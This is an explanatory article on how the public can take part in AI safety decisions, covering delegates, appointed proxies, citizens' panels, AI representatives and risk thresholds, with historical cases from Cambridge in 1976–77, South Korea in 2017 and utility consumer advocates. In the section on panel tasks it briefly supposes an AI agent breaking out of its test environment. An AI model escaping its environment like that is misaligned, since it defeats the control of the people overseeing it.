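# Public participation in AI safety decisions through delegates, proxies and citizens' panels

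## Who decides about AI safety, and how others can speak for the public

Public participation in AI safety decisions means that people who neither build nor regulate AI have some say in those decisions. These are choices about how much risk from an AI system is acceptable, or about whether to train, test, release, restrict or withdraw a system because of that risk. Very few people will ever take part in person, because the subject is technical, much of the information is secret, and a powerful model might affect too many people to gather in one place. Participation therefore happens mostly through others, who speak or vote for the people who are absent. Political theorists call this representation, and they were debating it long before computers existed.

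The case for involving the public starts from the fact that each of these decisions depends on values as well as technical evidence. Specialists can test how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but expertise in machine learning does not settle how much of that risk is worth bearing for the sake of new medicines. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes that the public set values and priorities and that experts work out the implementation. In practice the two roles overlap, since whoever picks the tests has already decided which harms matter. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, recently made a value judgement of this kind when he said that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for the technology's benefits and people's agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make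 that choice. Someone could agree with Altman about the trade and still share this objection.

### Who holds the decisions in late 2026

Developers make most decisions about AI safety. A company that builds frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, decides when to start training, which tests a model has to pass, whether its own staff may use the model for further research, which customers get access and when to withdraw it. It makes these decisions under a safety framework that it wrote and can rewrite. Such frameworks usually contain risk thresholds, which are stated levels of risk above which a system may not be developed or released.

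On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports an experimental rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from chief executive Dario Amodei's essay that explains the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve alignment (how closely the model's behaviour matches what people intend) and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and was not responding to an incident.

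Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile post on a personal blog, points out that Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed the delay among the risks for investors, five weeks before the essay presented it as a safety measure. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when the security work counts as finished.

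OpenAI had made a similar choice on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, at what it called a "real competitive cost". OpenAI's researchers could stop a release by raising concerns, but people outside the company could only read about it afterwards.

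These decisions were cautious, and people who favour caution may not object to them. But the few people who made them also decide when to go ahead. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released one new model on 22 September and two more on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was also holding back the general release of others. Altman does not seem to think that companies can settle this alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he co-signed on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. On the same day he wrote on X that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, but he named no procedure for making that decision.

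Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with them. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies have so far given less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a joint essay with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang that proposes a citizens' assembly, sees a more basic limit: the companies engage the evaluators and define the thresholds they apply. Even a fully independent evaluator would be checking whether a company stayed within its own limits, not deciding what those limits should be.

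OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a joint Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin replies that a public agency, the SEC, oversees FINRA, whereas no agency will oversee the new body.

Public authorities have less power over AI safety decisions than a newcomer might expect. In the United States, the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in late September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, is investigating the industry. Its chairman now also sits on a presidential "Super Intelligence Force" that manages relations with the companies under investigation. The companies have reportedly received conflicting messages about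 slowing down. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), a White House adviser told them they were free to slow down on their own, but Austin reports that Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory power against them if they tried.

The European Union has a binding AI Act, but amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postpone several duties for high-risk systems, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026). California's governor vetoed a frontier safety bill in 2024 and has now told state authorities to draft new proposals, including a possible "kill switch". The state has a narrower law, SB 53, and Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with it in addition to its own scaling policy. thezvi interprets the framework as written for the law and the scaling policy as the one meant for real use.

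That leaves legislators. Amodei wants a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI development in general. Such a law would move power from companies to agencies and licensed testers, but none of its elements concerns public participation. Its prospects are also uncertain. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

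Members of Congress already represent the public, which is a fair objection to building anything new. But voters in an election must cover every issue with one vote, and 80,000 Hours guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important driver of this election. Legislatures also write general rules and rarely decide on a particular training run.

### Four ways of taking part through others

An **appointed proxy** is a person or body that an authority names to speak or vote for members of the public who are not present, such as a lay member of a company's safety committee. Rose points to Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, as a working model for technology companies. However, Rose used to work at Meta. The board is also led by experts, so at best it resembles a public proxy.

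In liquid democracy, each person can vote directly or give someone else a **delegated vote**, which that person may pass on. Suppose Ana gives her vote to her cousin, a nurse, who gives both their votes to a security researcher. The researcher now casts three votes, including their own. If Ana dislikes the result, she can take her vote back before the next ballot.

A **citizens' panel** is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who learn about a question, discuss it and give a judgement. AI companies have some experience with this kind of public deliberation. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) describes two forums that Meta held with the Stanford laboratory where Siu is associate director. They brought together 1,500 people from six countries to discuss AI chatbots and agents, which is quite a different question from whether a company should train or release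 its next frontier model.

An **AI representative** is an AI agent that states opinions or votes on behalf of a particular person, for instance after interviewing them about their views. It differs from software that only supports discussion, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Siu mentions. The Habermas Machine helps a group find common ground, but the members still speak for themselves.

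The costs in this table are rough rankings, since a budget depends heavily on the size of the exercise.

| Route | Who chooses the representative | Whom the representative answers to | Time asked of the public | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed proxy | A company, government or court | The appointer, unless the rules add a duty to the public | Almost none | Low: fees and a small staff |
| Delegated vote | Each voter | The voters, who can take their votes back | Minutes to pass on a vote, longer to follow its use | Mostly fixed: secure voting and identity checks |
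| Citizens' panel | A lottery among those willing to serve | Nobody who can dismiss them | Hours or days for those drawn, none for the rest | High per member: recruitment, pay, experts, moderators |
| AI representative | The person, or an organiser who builds agents for a sample | The person, if they can inspect and correct the agent | An interview or questionnaire, then checking | Low per extra agent, higher for testing it |

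### Polls, consultations, referendums and protest

Polls are the cheapest way to hear from the public, and in polls on AI, majorities favour stronger safety measures. Austin cites surveys in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63% a pause in AI development and data centre construction, and 86% independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Poll respondents answer only for themselves, usually without preparation, and a statistician generalises from their answers. Frazier (2026) says in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only broad indicators of how the public may judge different proposals. For example, Anthropic could not determine from 63% support for a pause whether six weeks is long enough.

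Survey answers also depend on the scenario in the question. In an 11-country survey from spring 2024 that Social Europe describes, demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. Unlike poll respondents, panel members can ask an economist which of those scenarios is likely.

An open consultation invites anyone to comment, which in practice favours organisations that have staff to write the comments. In a referendum voters decide directly, without a representative, and the question has to fit on a ballot paper. Protesters may claim to speak for the public, but they choose themselves. The same is true of the more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who, Landemore and Tang report, have called on the US government to back an international slowdown. They know a great deal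 about the systems, but no one outside the companies chose them. Campaigns such as the Citizens' Track on AI, which wants citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance, are calling for a channel for the public but do not yet provide one.

### What it means to represent someone

Hanna Pitkin, an American political theorist, set out the standard distinctions in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She found that people mean several different things when they say one person represents another, and arguments go wrong when they shift from one meaning to another.

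One meaning of representation is *authorisation*, where a representative has received the right to act for others beforehand. Thomas Hobbes held a version of this view. Pitkin objects that it counts everything the representative does within that authority as representation, however badly it serves people. Another meaning is *accountability*, where a representative must answer afterwards to people who can remove them. This definition doesn't cover how the representative should behave before then. A third is *resemblance*, which Pitkin calls descriptive representation. John Adams wanted a legislature to be a portrait of the people in miniature. Pitkin observes that a portrait does not act, and that we hold people to account for their actions rather than their characteristics.

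Pitkin then turns to how representatives should act. A *delegate* follows the instructions of the people represented. A *trustee* uses their own judgement about what is in those people's interest, which is what Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 he would do. Pitkin thinks that either role, taken to an extreme, stops being representation, because someone who only carries out orders is a tool and someone who ignores people's wishes altogether is ruling them. On her account, a representative acts in people's interest, stays responsive to them, and owes them a good explanation when departing from what they want.

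Each of the four routes is strong on some of these counts and weak on others. An appointed proxy is authorised by the appointer, not by the people whose interests are at stake. Delegated votes do well on authorisation and accountability but may do badly on resemblance, because the people who collect many votes may not resemble those who gave them. Despite the word "delegated", whoever receives such a vote is normally free to use it as they see fit, which makes them a trustee in Pitkin's sense. Members of a citizens' panel are chosen to resemble the public. They are also trustees, since organisers ask them to make up their own minds after hearing the evidence, but the wider public did not authorise them and cannot dismiss them.

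An AI representative seems to be the purest kind of delegate, because it is supposed to give the answer its person would give. This works when the person has thought about the question. But few people have a view on how long a company should wait before using a new model to build the next one. On such questions the AI has to guess, using judgement that the person may never have agreed to trust.

### The questions to answer

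Anyone who sets up a process of this kind, or has to judge one, needs answers to the following, roughly in this order.

1. Which safety decision is open to the public, and can their answer still change it?
2. If someone appoints a proxy, who does the appointing, on what instructions, and who can dismiss the proxy?
3. If people pass on their votes, how many votes can one person collect, and can the voters see what happens to them?
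4. If a lottery picks a panel, who accepted the invitation, who declined, and who chose the evidence the members heard?
5. If AI agents speak for people, how closely do their answers match what those people say themselves?
6. Did the participants end up better informed, and compared with whom?
7. Who gains from a particular answer, and how would an outsider notice if they had steered the process towards it?
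8. What has the decision-maker promised to do with the result, and by what date?
9. How much of the case for the process rests on evidence from real decisions, and how much on analogy?

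## Choosing which safety decision to put to the public

Which safety decision to open to the public depends on why the public should have a say at all. The usual argument has three premises:

1. A safety decision combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about whether that much risk is acceptable.
2. Expertise in estimating a risk gives nobody special authority to judge whether it is acceptable.
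3. People who bear a risk have a claim to take part in judging it.

If all three are true, developers and their technical advisers should not settle AI safety decisions alone. It does not follow that the public should make the final decision, or that a panel would represent the public better than a legislature does.

### Testing the premises

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Even a perfect estimate of both would not be enough to decide whether to release a model. Someone has to weigh the harm against the benefits, decide how much to spend on reducing it, and choose how cautious to be where the estimate is weak. Companies make these judgements even if they never write them down. For example, if a company releases a model that adds 0.01% to the chance that a terrorist acquires a biological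 weapon, it has accepted that added risk.

The objection that nobody can cleanly separate estimates from values is largely right. Evaluators choose which harms to test for and what period an estimate covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month window might suit companies' yearly planning, but it would miss a weapon that takes several years to develop. This seemingly technical choice could remove most of the risk from the total. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a workshop with developers, officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries, similarly says that precise probabilities can hide the value judgements behind them.

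Experts make more value judgements than they seemed to, so this overlap does not justify leaving everything to them. A panel needs to be able to ask evaluators what they left out and why.

Expert regulators disagree enormously about what risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain's Health and Safety Commission treated 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss environment office set these limits at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The activities differ, which must explain some of the gap, but engineering knowledge seems unlikely to account for a difference that large.

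Some participants in an expert survey warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to give meaningful input (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). This is a strong objection to asking lay people to estimate a risk. It is a weaker objection to asking them what risk is acceptable, but it still applies, because a person who cannot tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million cannot judge either risk. Time and good explanations help with that, though experiments are needed to find out how much panel members really learn. Experts also have a weakness, since many of them work for companies that profit from a release.

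Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that the dangers of advanced AI fall on everyone, so private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is safe enough. The case for public involvement is weaker in air travel. Passengers bear the risk of a crash but don't vote on the American limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, and few complain. However, they can choose not to fly, whereas nobody can opt out of an engineered epidemic. Aviation also has a long accident record to learn from.

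The premise supports at most a say in the decision, not a veto, because if everyone exposed to a risk had to consent, one refusal could block any release. The people exposed to AI risks also live all over the world, while most panels come from one country. An organiser who takes the premise seriously should admit that a national panel leaves out most of the people with a claim to a say.

### Four tasks for a panel

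Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks that people tend to group together as AI governance. The division is useful because the tasks demand very different things of the people who do them, though the post is a short essay by a supporter of assemblies and does not test the scheme on a real case.

Panels are best suited to **stating values**. Members say what society should care about and how much risk it should bear in return, which requires reflection but not an urgent diagnosis of a problem. Xiyue gives the example of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while discussing who should bear the burden. A panel on AI could consider how long a company should wait before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has set this period at 14 days on its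 own authority.

**Diagnosing a technical incident** is the task least suited to a panel. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, engineers have to read the logs, find the fault and fix it, perhaps within hours. A panel takes weeks to convene and has no training in this work, and the details it would need might help the next attacker. Xiyue adds that citizens may still be able to understand the basics of an incident.

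**Choosing an emergency response** is harder to classify. There is no time to deliberate, but the choice requires value judgments, such as how many users to cut off to contain a threat. Xiyue proposes that an assembly help set limits in advance so that officials can act fast within them.

**Reviewing conduct afterwards** also suits a panel, according to Xiyue, because members can compare what an institution did with the norms people expected it to follow. The post does not discuss two difficulties. Reviewers know the outcome, so they may excuse a reckless decision that turned out well. They also need to find out what the decision-makers knew at the time, and the company under review holds most of those records. A review panel therefore needs the power to demand documents, and specialists have to finish their diagnosis before the panel starts.

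### Secrets, hazards and deadlines

Companies keep model weights, training methods and release plans secret for commercial reasons and to prevent theft. Other information, such as instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, is dangerous no matter who owns it. To judge acceptable risk, a panel needs to know what could happen, how likely evaluators think it is, how they reached that estimate, and what people would lose by waiting. It does not need the weights or the hazardous instructions.

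Specialists with access can summarise the material the panel cannot see, but the panel then depends on whoever writes the summary. It is sensible to have two people with access and opposing interests check the summary, and to tell the panel what kind of material is missing. Even a specialist with access may not have all the relevant information. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them.

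Timing is at least as difficult. The two lay bodies described at the end of this section needed about four months and three months. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model for about six weeks, and it has a separate 14-day wait before using a new model for research. Both periods would be too short for either body. The authorities also stopped the disputed activity while each body worked, which a company racing its competitors will be reluctant to do. A recurring decision, such as a limit for every future model, is therefore a better candidate than a release planned for next month.

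### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. A *capability threshold* is an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, that requires the developer to add safeguards or stop once a model has it. The limits in companies' safety frameworks are mostly capability thresholds. Evaluators can test a capability fairly directly, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

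Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. First someone sets the risk threshold. Specialists then map the routes by which a model could lead to the harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where the risk along those routes would cross the risk threshold.

Risk thresholds are attractive mainly because they address the harm itself. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and estimates of AI risk are already unreliable because there are few past incidents to learn from. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to settle them. They consider regulators the most legitimate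 actors to define risk thresholds, and mention public consultation only as something regulators could include.

The risk threshold is the better question for a panel, because it contains the value judgement and people can discuss it without knowing any machine learning. However, specialists must translate the panel's answer into a capability threshold before it affects any release. Participants in the OECD workshop named this kind of translation as a separate difficulty. A company could satisfy a capability threshold that no longer matches the risk the panel accepted, and the panel members could not tell. Whoever runs the process should decide beforehand who will do the translation and whether to publish it.

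Specialists are lukewarm about public input. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. Respondents firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels of stakeholders (1.08), made up of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people rather than people drawn by lot.

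The experts also rated who should provide input:

| Source of input | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

The public came last, behind the companies whose products the thresholds would restrict. Yet the experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within them (1.44). Academics and civil society staff made up nearly half of those who gave their sector, so the top two rows may partly reflect respondents favouring their own groups. The experts were neutral on a strict rule against deploying a system that exceeds a risk threshold (0.00), mainly because they distrust current risk estimates.

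The researchers also ran an open consultation on an OECD website, and 45 people responded. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. At least three respondents had also taken part in the expert survey. The OECD had advertised the consultation on its own site, by email and on LinkedIn, so the responses are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

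### A worked example

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 of them. A company wants to release a model that would raise the chance to 3 in 10,000. The added 2 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths equals 0.2 expected deaths a year.

| Part of the decision | What evaluators estimate | What the public can judge |
|---|---|---|
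| Probability | 1 in 10,000 without the release, 3 in 10,000 with it | Whether to compare with a world without such models or one where rivals already sell them |
| Harm | About 1,000 deaths per attack | Whether 1,000 deaths at once are worse than 1,000 separate ones |
| Benefit | Lives saved by new medicines, for example | Whether the benefit justifies the risk, and whether the people at risk share in it |
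| Safeguards | How far each one lowers the risk, and its cost | How much cost or delay to accept |
| Uncertainty | How wrong the figures could be, and in which direction | How large a safety margin to demand |

The choice of comparison in the first row matters because if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a company can say that its own adds almost no risk. Every later company can say the same. Koessler and colleagues warn that if estimates also count the models that competitors are expected to release, each company may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

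The panel's verdict may well also depend on how the risk is described, if it hears only one description. It is equally accurate to say that the release triples the risk or that it adds an average of one death every five years, although those deaths would come from an attack expected once every 5,000 years.

Limits from other industries give conflicting answers about the release. Spread over 50 million people, 0.2 deaths a year gives each person an extra annual risk of 1 in 250 million, far below the 1 in a million that many regulators use as a limit for individuals. Yet the increase alone is twice the level that Britain treats as unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Evaluators can do both calculations, but choosing which limit to apply is a value judgement.

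Suppose the estimated increase of 0.2 expected deaths a year could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so that the true figure could be anywhere between 0.02 and 2. These errors do not cancel out. If 0.02, 0.2 and 2 are equally likely, the average is 0.74, nearly four times the original estimate.

The panel must then decide what a company should do when nobody can tell 0.02 deaths a year from 2, rather than whether 0.2 is acceptable. Newman and colleagues recommend building safety margins into thresholds. A panel that would tolerate 0.2 deaths might therefore require an estimate of no more than 0.02, so that the true figure stays within its limit even if the estimate is ten times too low. This would also block some releases that are safe enough, and the medicines they would make possible. The panel could instead allow a small release first and ask the evaluators for better evidence.

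### Cambridge, 1976–77

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by combining DNA from different sources. Some of the university's biologists thought it dangerous, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a transcript of the hearings, records Mayor Alfred Vellucci telling the Harvard delegation to spell out its abbreviations because most people in the room, including him, were lay people. When asked whether there was zero risk, scientists answered in probabilities, which was poorly received, according to a fiftieth-anniversary account in Cambridge Day, a local newspaper.

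The council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. These experiments needed P3 or P4 laboratories, the two highest of four levels of physical containment. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

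Sullivan (1976) explained whom he had chosen and why in a letter to the council. He had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would have spent their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

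Sullivan instead picked nine residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital and a doctor specialising in infectious diseases. They were lay people in DNA research, but hardly a cross-section of the city. Because he chose them himself, they were appointed proxies rather than a panel drawn by lot. Later accounts give the number of members as seven or eight. Part of the difference may be explained by the health commissioner, whom Sullivan had named as chair but who was no longer chairing by January.

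The board's mandate was to consider whether P3-level research might harm public health, and to advise the health commissioner. Taken literally, this required the board to estimate a risk, the part of the job for which lay people are least qualified. But the board could question specialists, ask for laboratory designs and the universities' own safety reports, and hire scientific consultants if Sullivan approved. According to Cambridge Day, it met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would.

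The board agreed unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra conditions. The most important required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside the laboratory. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that two Harvard scientists on opposite sides were both impressed by the board. George Wald, who opposed the research, praised it for educating itself and for its sober judgement. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought the rule on bacteria was strict enough for P4 experiments. Daniel Hayes, the board's chairman, defended the rule as an extra precaution that caused researchers little trouble, and said it came from a study at the University of Michigan.

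So besides judging what was acceptable, the members had set technical conditions by borrowing from specialists. Praise from both camps is good evidence that the process was fair, but weaker evidence that the conditions were right.

On 7 February 1977 the council passed the board's conditions into law by nine votes to none. Vellucci had first tried to ban the research altogether and lost, Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also required laboratories to test their organisms for resistance to antibiotics and to report unusual illnesses among staff. It prohibited experiments more hazardous than those the board had considered, and set a fine of $200 a day for violations. A new city committee could inspect laboratories. When it inspected Harvard's new laboratory in 1978, the committee's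 chairman asked for precautions even against vandalism, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed* (1978).

The committee still exists. Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city and that no known public health crisis anywhere has come from recombinant DNA research. So the lay board's decision to allow the work looks right in hindsight. It is impossible to tell whether the extra conditions prevented any harm. The committee's present chairman, who is not a neutral judge of its work, claims that clear local rules helped attract the industry.

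One councillor, Barbara Ackerman, said that if scientists could not do the research in their laboratories, they would do it in their basements in Belmont, the next town. The limit she saw to the city's power applies even more strongly to AI.

### Shin-Gori 5 and 6, 2017

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to stop work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. They were already nearly 30% complete. His government suspended construction rather than cancelling the reactors, and asked a citizens' panel whether work should resume. Safety was a central issue, along with electricity prices and the money already spent.

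A nine-member committee led by a former Supreme Court judge organised the process but did not vote on the question. It surveyed about 20,000 people and chose a panel of 500 of them by stratified lottery to match the population in sex, age and existing opinion about the reactors. The panel members spent about a month studying materials from both sides, then met for three days in October, and 471 completed the process. In the final survey, 59.5% favoured resuming construction and 40.5% favoured stopping it permanently. Before the process began, over a third of the public was undecided.

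The government accepted the verdict within days, even though the president had promised otherwise, and construction resumed. The government was well placed to carry out either decision because a state-controlled company was building the reactors. No government has that kind of control over OpenAI or Anthropic.

The committee had also asked the panel a much broader question about the future of nuclear power, and 53.2% wanted the country to use less of it. Moon's government cited this result to support its plan to phase out nuclear power. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, abandoned the phase-out after taking office in 2022, and work on the two reactors continued.

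## Appointing people to speak for the public

The nine residents whom Sullivan appointed in Cambridge answered one question and finished within months. A standing proxy stays in place and deals with each new decision. This gives it time to learn the subject and check whether a company kept last year's promises, but also time to grow friendly with the people it is supposed to watch.

### The terms of the appointment

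Suppose a company gives a lay member a seat on the seven-person committee that decides whether a model is safe to release. Her influence depends on her powers, which are hard to tell from the title "public member". If she can only advise, the other six can ignore her advice, unless the rules make them answer her objections in writing. If she has a vote, it changes the outcome only when the others split three to three. A veto would let her stop a release alone, so the company would be very careful about whom it appointed. A right of appeal to a regulator or court is weaker than a veto but usually more useful than a single vote, because the company then has to defend its decision to someone it did not choose.

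A public representative's powers are of little use without information. If she sees only the slides that the company's safety team prepared for the meeting, she can object only to what is on them. She needs a right to see the underlying test results, and money to hire someone who can interpret them. In return, she will have to keep some of this information secret. But if she had to keep everything secret, the public would never learn of her objections. A sensible compromise is to let her publish how she voted and why, leaving out hazardous details and trade secrets.

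A proxy whom the company pays and can dismiss at any time has good reasons to avoid conflict with it. A fixed term helps, as does paying her from a levy that the company cannot withhold. But somebody must be able to remove a proxy who does the job badly. If only her fellow proxies can do that, the public has no more control over her than the company does.

### Tripartism

The best-known argument for giving outsiders a permanent role in regulation comes from the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, begin with a regulator and a firm that deal with each other for years. Their argument runs as follows:

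1. Both sides do better if they cooperate. The firm fixes faults when the inspector points them out, and the inspector doesn't prosecute every lapse. Each behaves well because the other can retaliate next time.
2. This only works if the inspector has discretion and the two sides expect to keep meeting.
3. Those same conditions make capture easier. An inspector with discretion can overlook a serious breach, and a firm that meets the same inspector every month has many chances to make that worthwhile.
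4. The usual remedies are to limit discretion, to have one agency cover several industries, and to rotate staff. They make capture harder, but they also break up the relationship on which cooperation depends.
5. It would be better to keep the relationship and add a third party. A public interest group should receive all the information the regulator has, sit at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate, and have the same right to take the firm to court.
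6. A firm that has won over the inspector then gains little, because the group can see the breach and act on it.

Tripartism makes capture more expensive but does not rule it out. Suppose a company saves $10 million by skipping a safety test. It would be willing to spend up to that much on lobbying, favours and future jobs to make an inspector look away. If a public interest group can also go to court, the company has to win over both the inspector and the group, which costs more but might still cost less than $10 million.

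Ayres and Braithwaite also conclude, to their own surprise, that some forms of capture are desirable. An inspector who ignores a pointless paperwork rule because the firm has made its plant safer may look captured, but the public is better off. A public interest group could destroy this kind of bargain by insisting on prosecuting every breach, and groups that raise money by fighting companies may be tempted to do so.

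One objection is that a company can capture the group too. Its leaders may want industry donations or jobs, or may care more about their own cause than about the people they speak for. Adding a fourth body to watch the third doesn't solve the problem, because the fourth could also be captured. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the role must be contestable, meaning that rival groups can compete for it. A group that becomes too lenient with the company then risks being exposed and replaced by a rival.

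This reply works best where rivals can see what the group has been doing. In AI safety they often can't, because the group would have promised to keep what it saw confidential. An organiser could reduce this problem by giving the seat for a fixed term, publishing the group's votes and reasons after a delay, and opening the seat to competition each time.

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the pair's wider programme, argues more generally that they do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, so their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. Competition between groups favours people who are already organised. In Ontario, consumers could be represented at hearings on energy prices, but large industrial and commercial consumers dominated that representation, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario’s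 Energy Sector* (2016). Households had no comparable organisation. One remedy is to pay somebody to represent them, as most American states have done for decades.

### Consumer advocates in American utility regulation

Most American households cannot choose who runs their power lines, so a state commission decides how much the utility may charge. It does this in a rate review, a formal hearing with evidence and witnesses. In the 1970s, energy costs rose steeply and legislators worried that utilities had captured the commissions. According to the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, legislators created consumer advocates because individual customers could not realistically take part in such complex legal proceedings.

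Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller count 33 states that set up a consumer advocate's office by law (*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, 2013). The governor appoints its head in 15 of them, the attorney general in seven, and a legislative committee or someone else in the other 11. In 2009 a typical office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1–2 million. According to the National Council on Electricity Policy (2022), the money comes from the state budget or a fee on utility bills, while non-profit advocates also rely on donations and membership dues.

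These advocates have no vote, but they receive everything the utility files with the commission in a rate case, can call their own witnesses, and can appeal to the courts. The right to appeal gives them influence because commissioners have to base their decision on the evidence, and a court could overturn it if they ignored an advocate's argument without giving a reason.

In 2006, for example, Commonwealth Edison asked the Illinois commission for an extra $337 million a year, including a return on equity (the profit allowed on shareholders' investment) of 11.0%. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer advocate, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for much less. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%. The commission did not accept the Board's exact figure, but it commented on the value of the Board's approach and allowed only 10.045%.

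To look beyond a single case, Fremeth and colleagues collected all 1,349 major rate reviews of electric utilities between 1980 and 2007, covering 186 companies. Utilities usually choose when to ask for a review. If advocates deter them from making weak requests, the cases that reach a hearing are not comparable with those in other states. The researchers therefore estimated how likely a review was, and then what return the commission allowed when one took place. They also controlled for fuel costs, interest rates, state politics and fixed differences between states.

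Fremeth and colleagues found that commissions in states with an advocate allowed utilities returns 0.45 percentage points lower than commissions in states without one, against an average of 13.5%. This cost the average utility $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income. Utilities in states with an advocate were also 14 percentage points less likely to go through a review in a given year. The researchers think these utilities kept their costs down because they expected a challenge. RMI, an American energy think tank, cites a 2013 estimate that households in some states saved $42 a year, or 3.6% of the average electricity bill.

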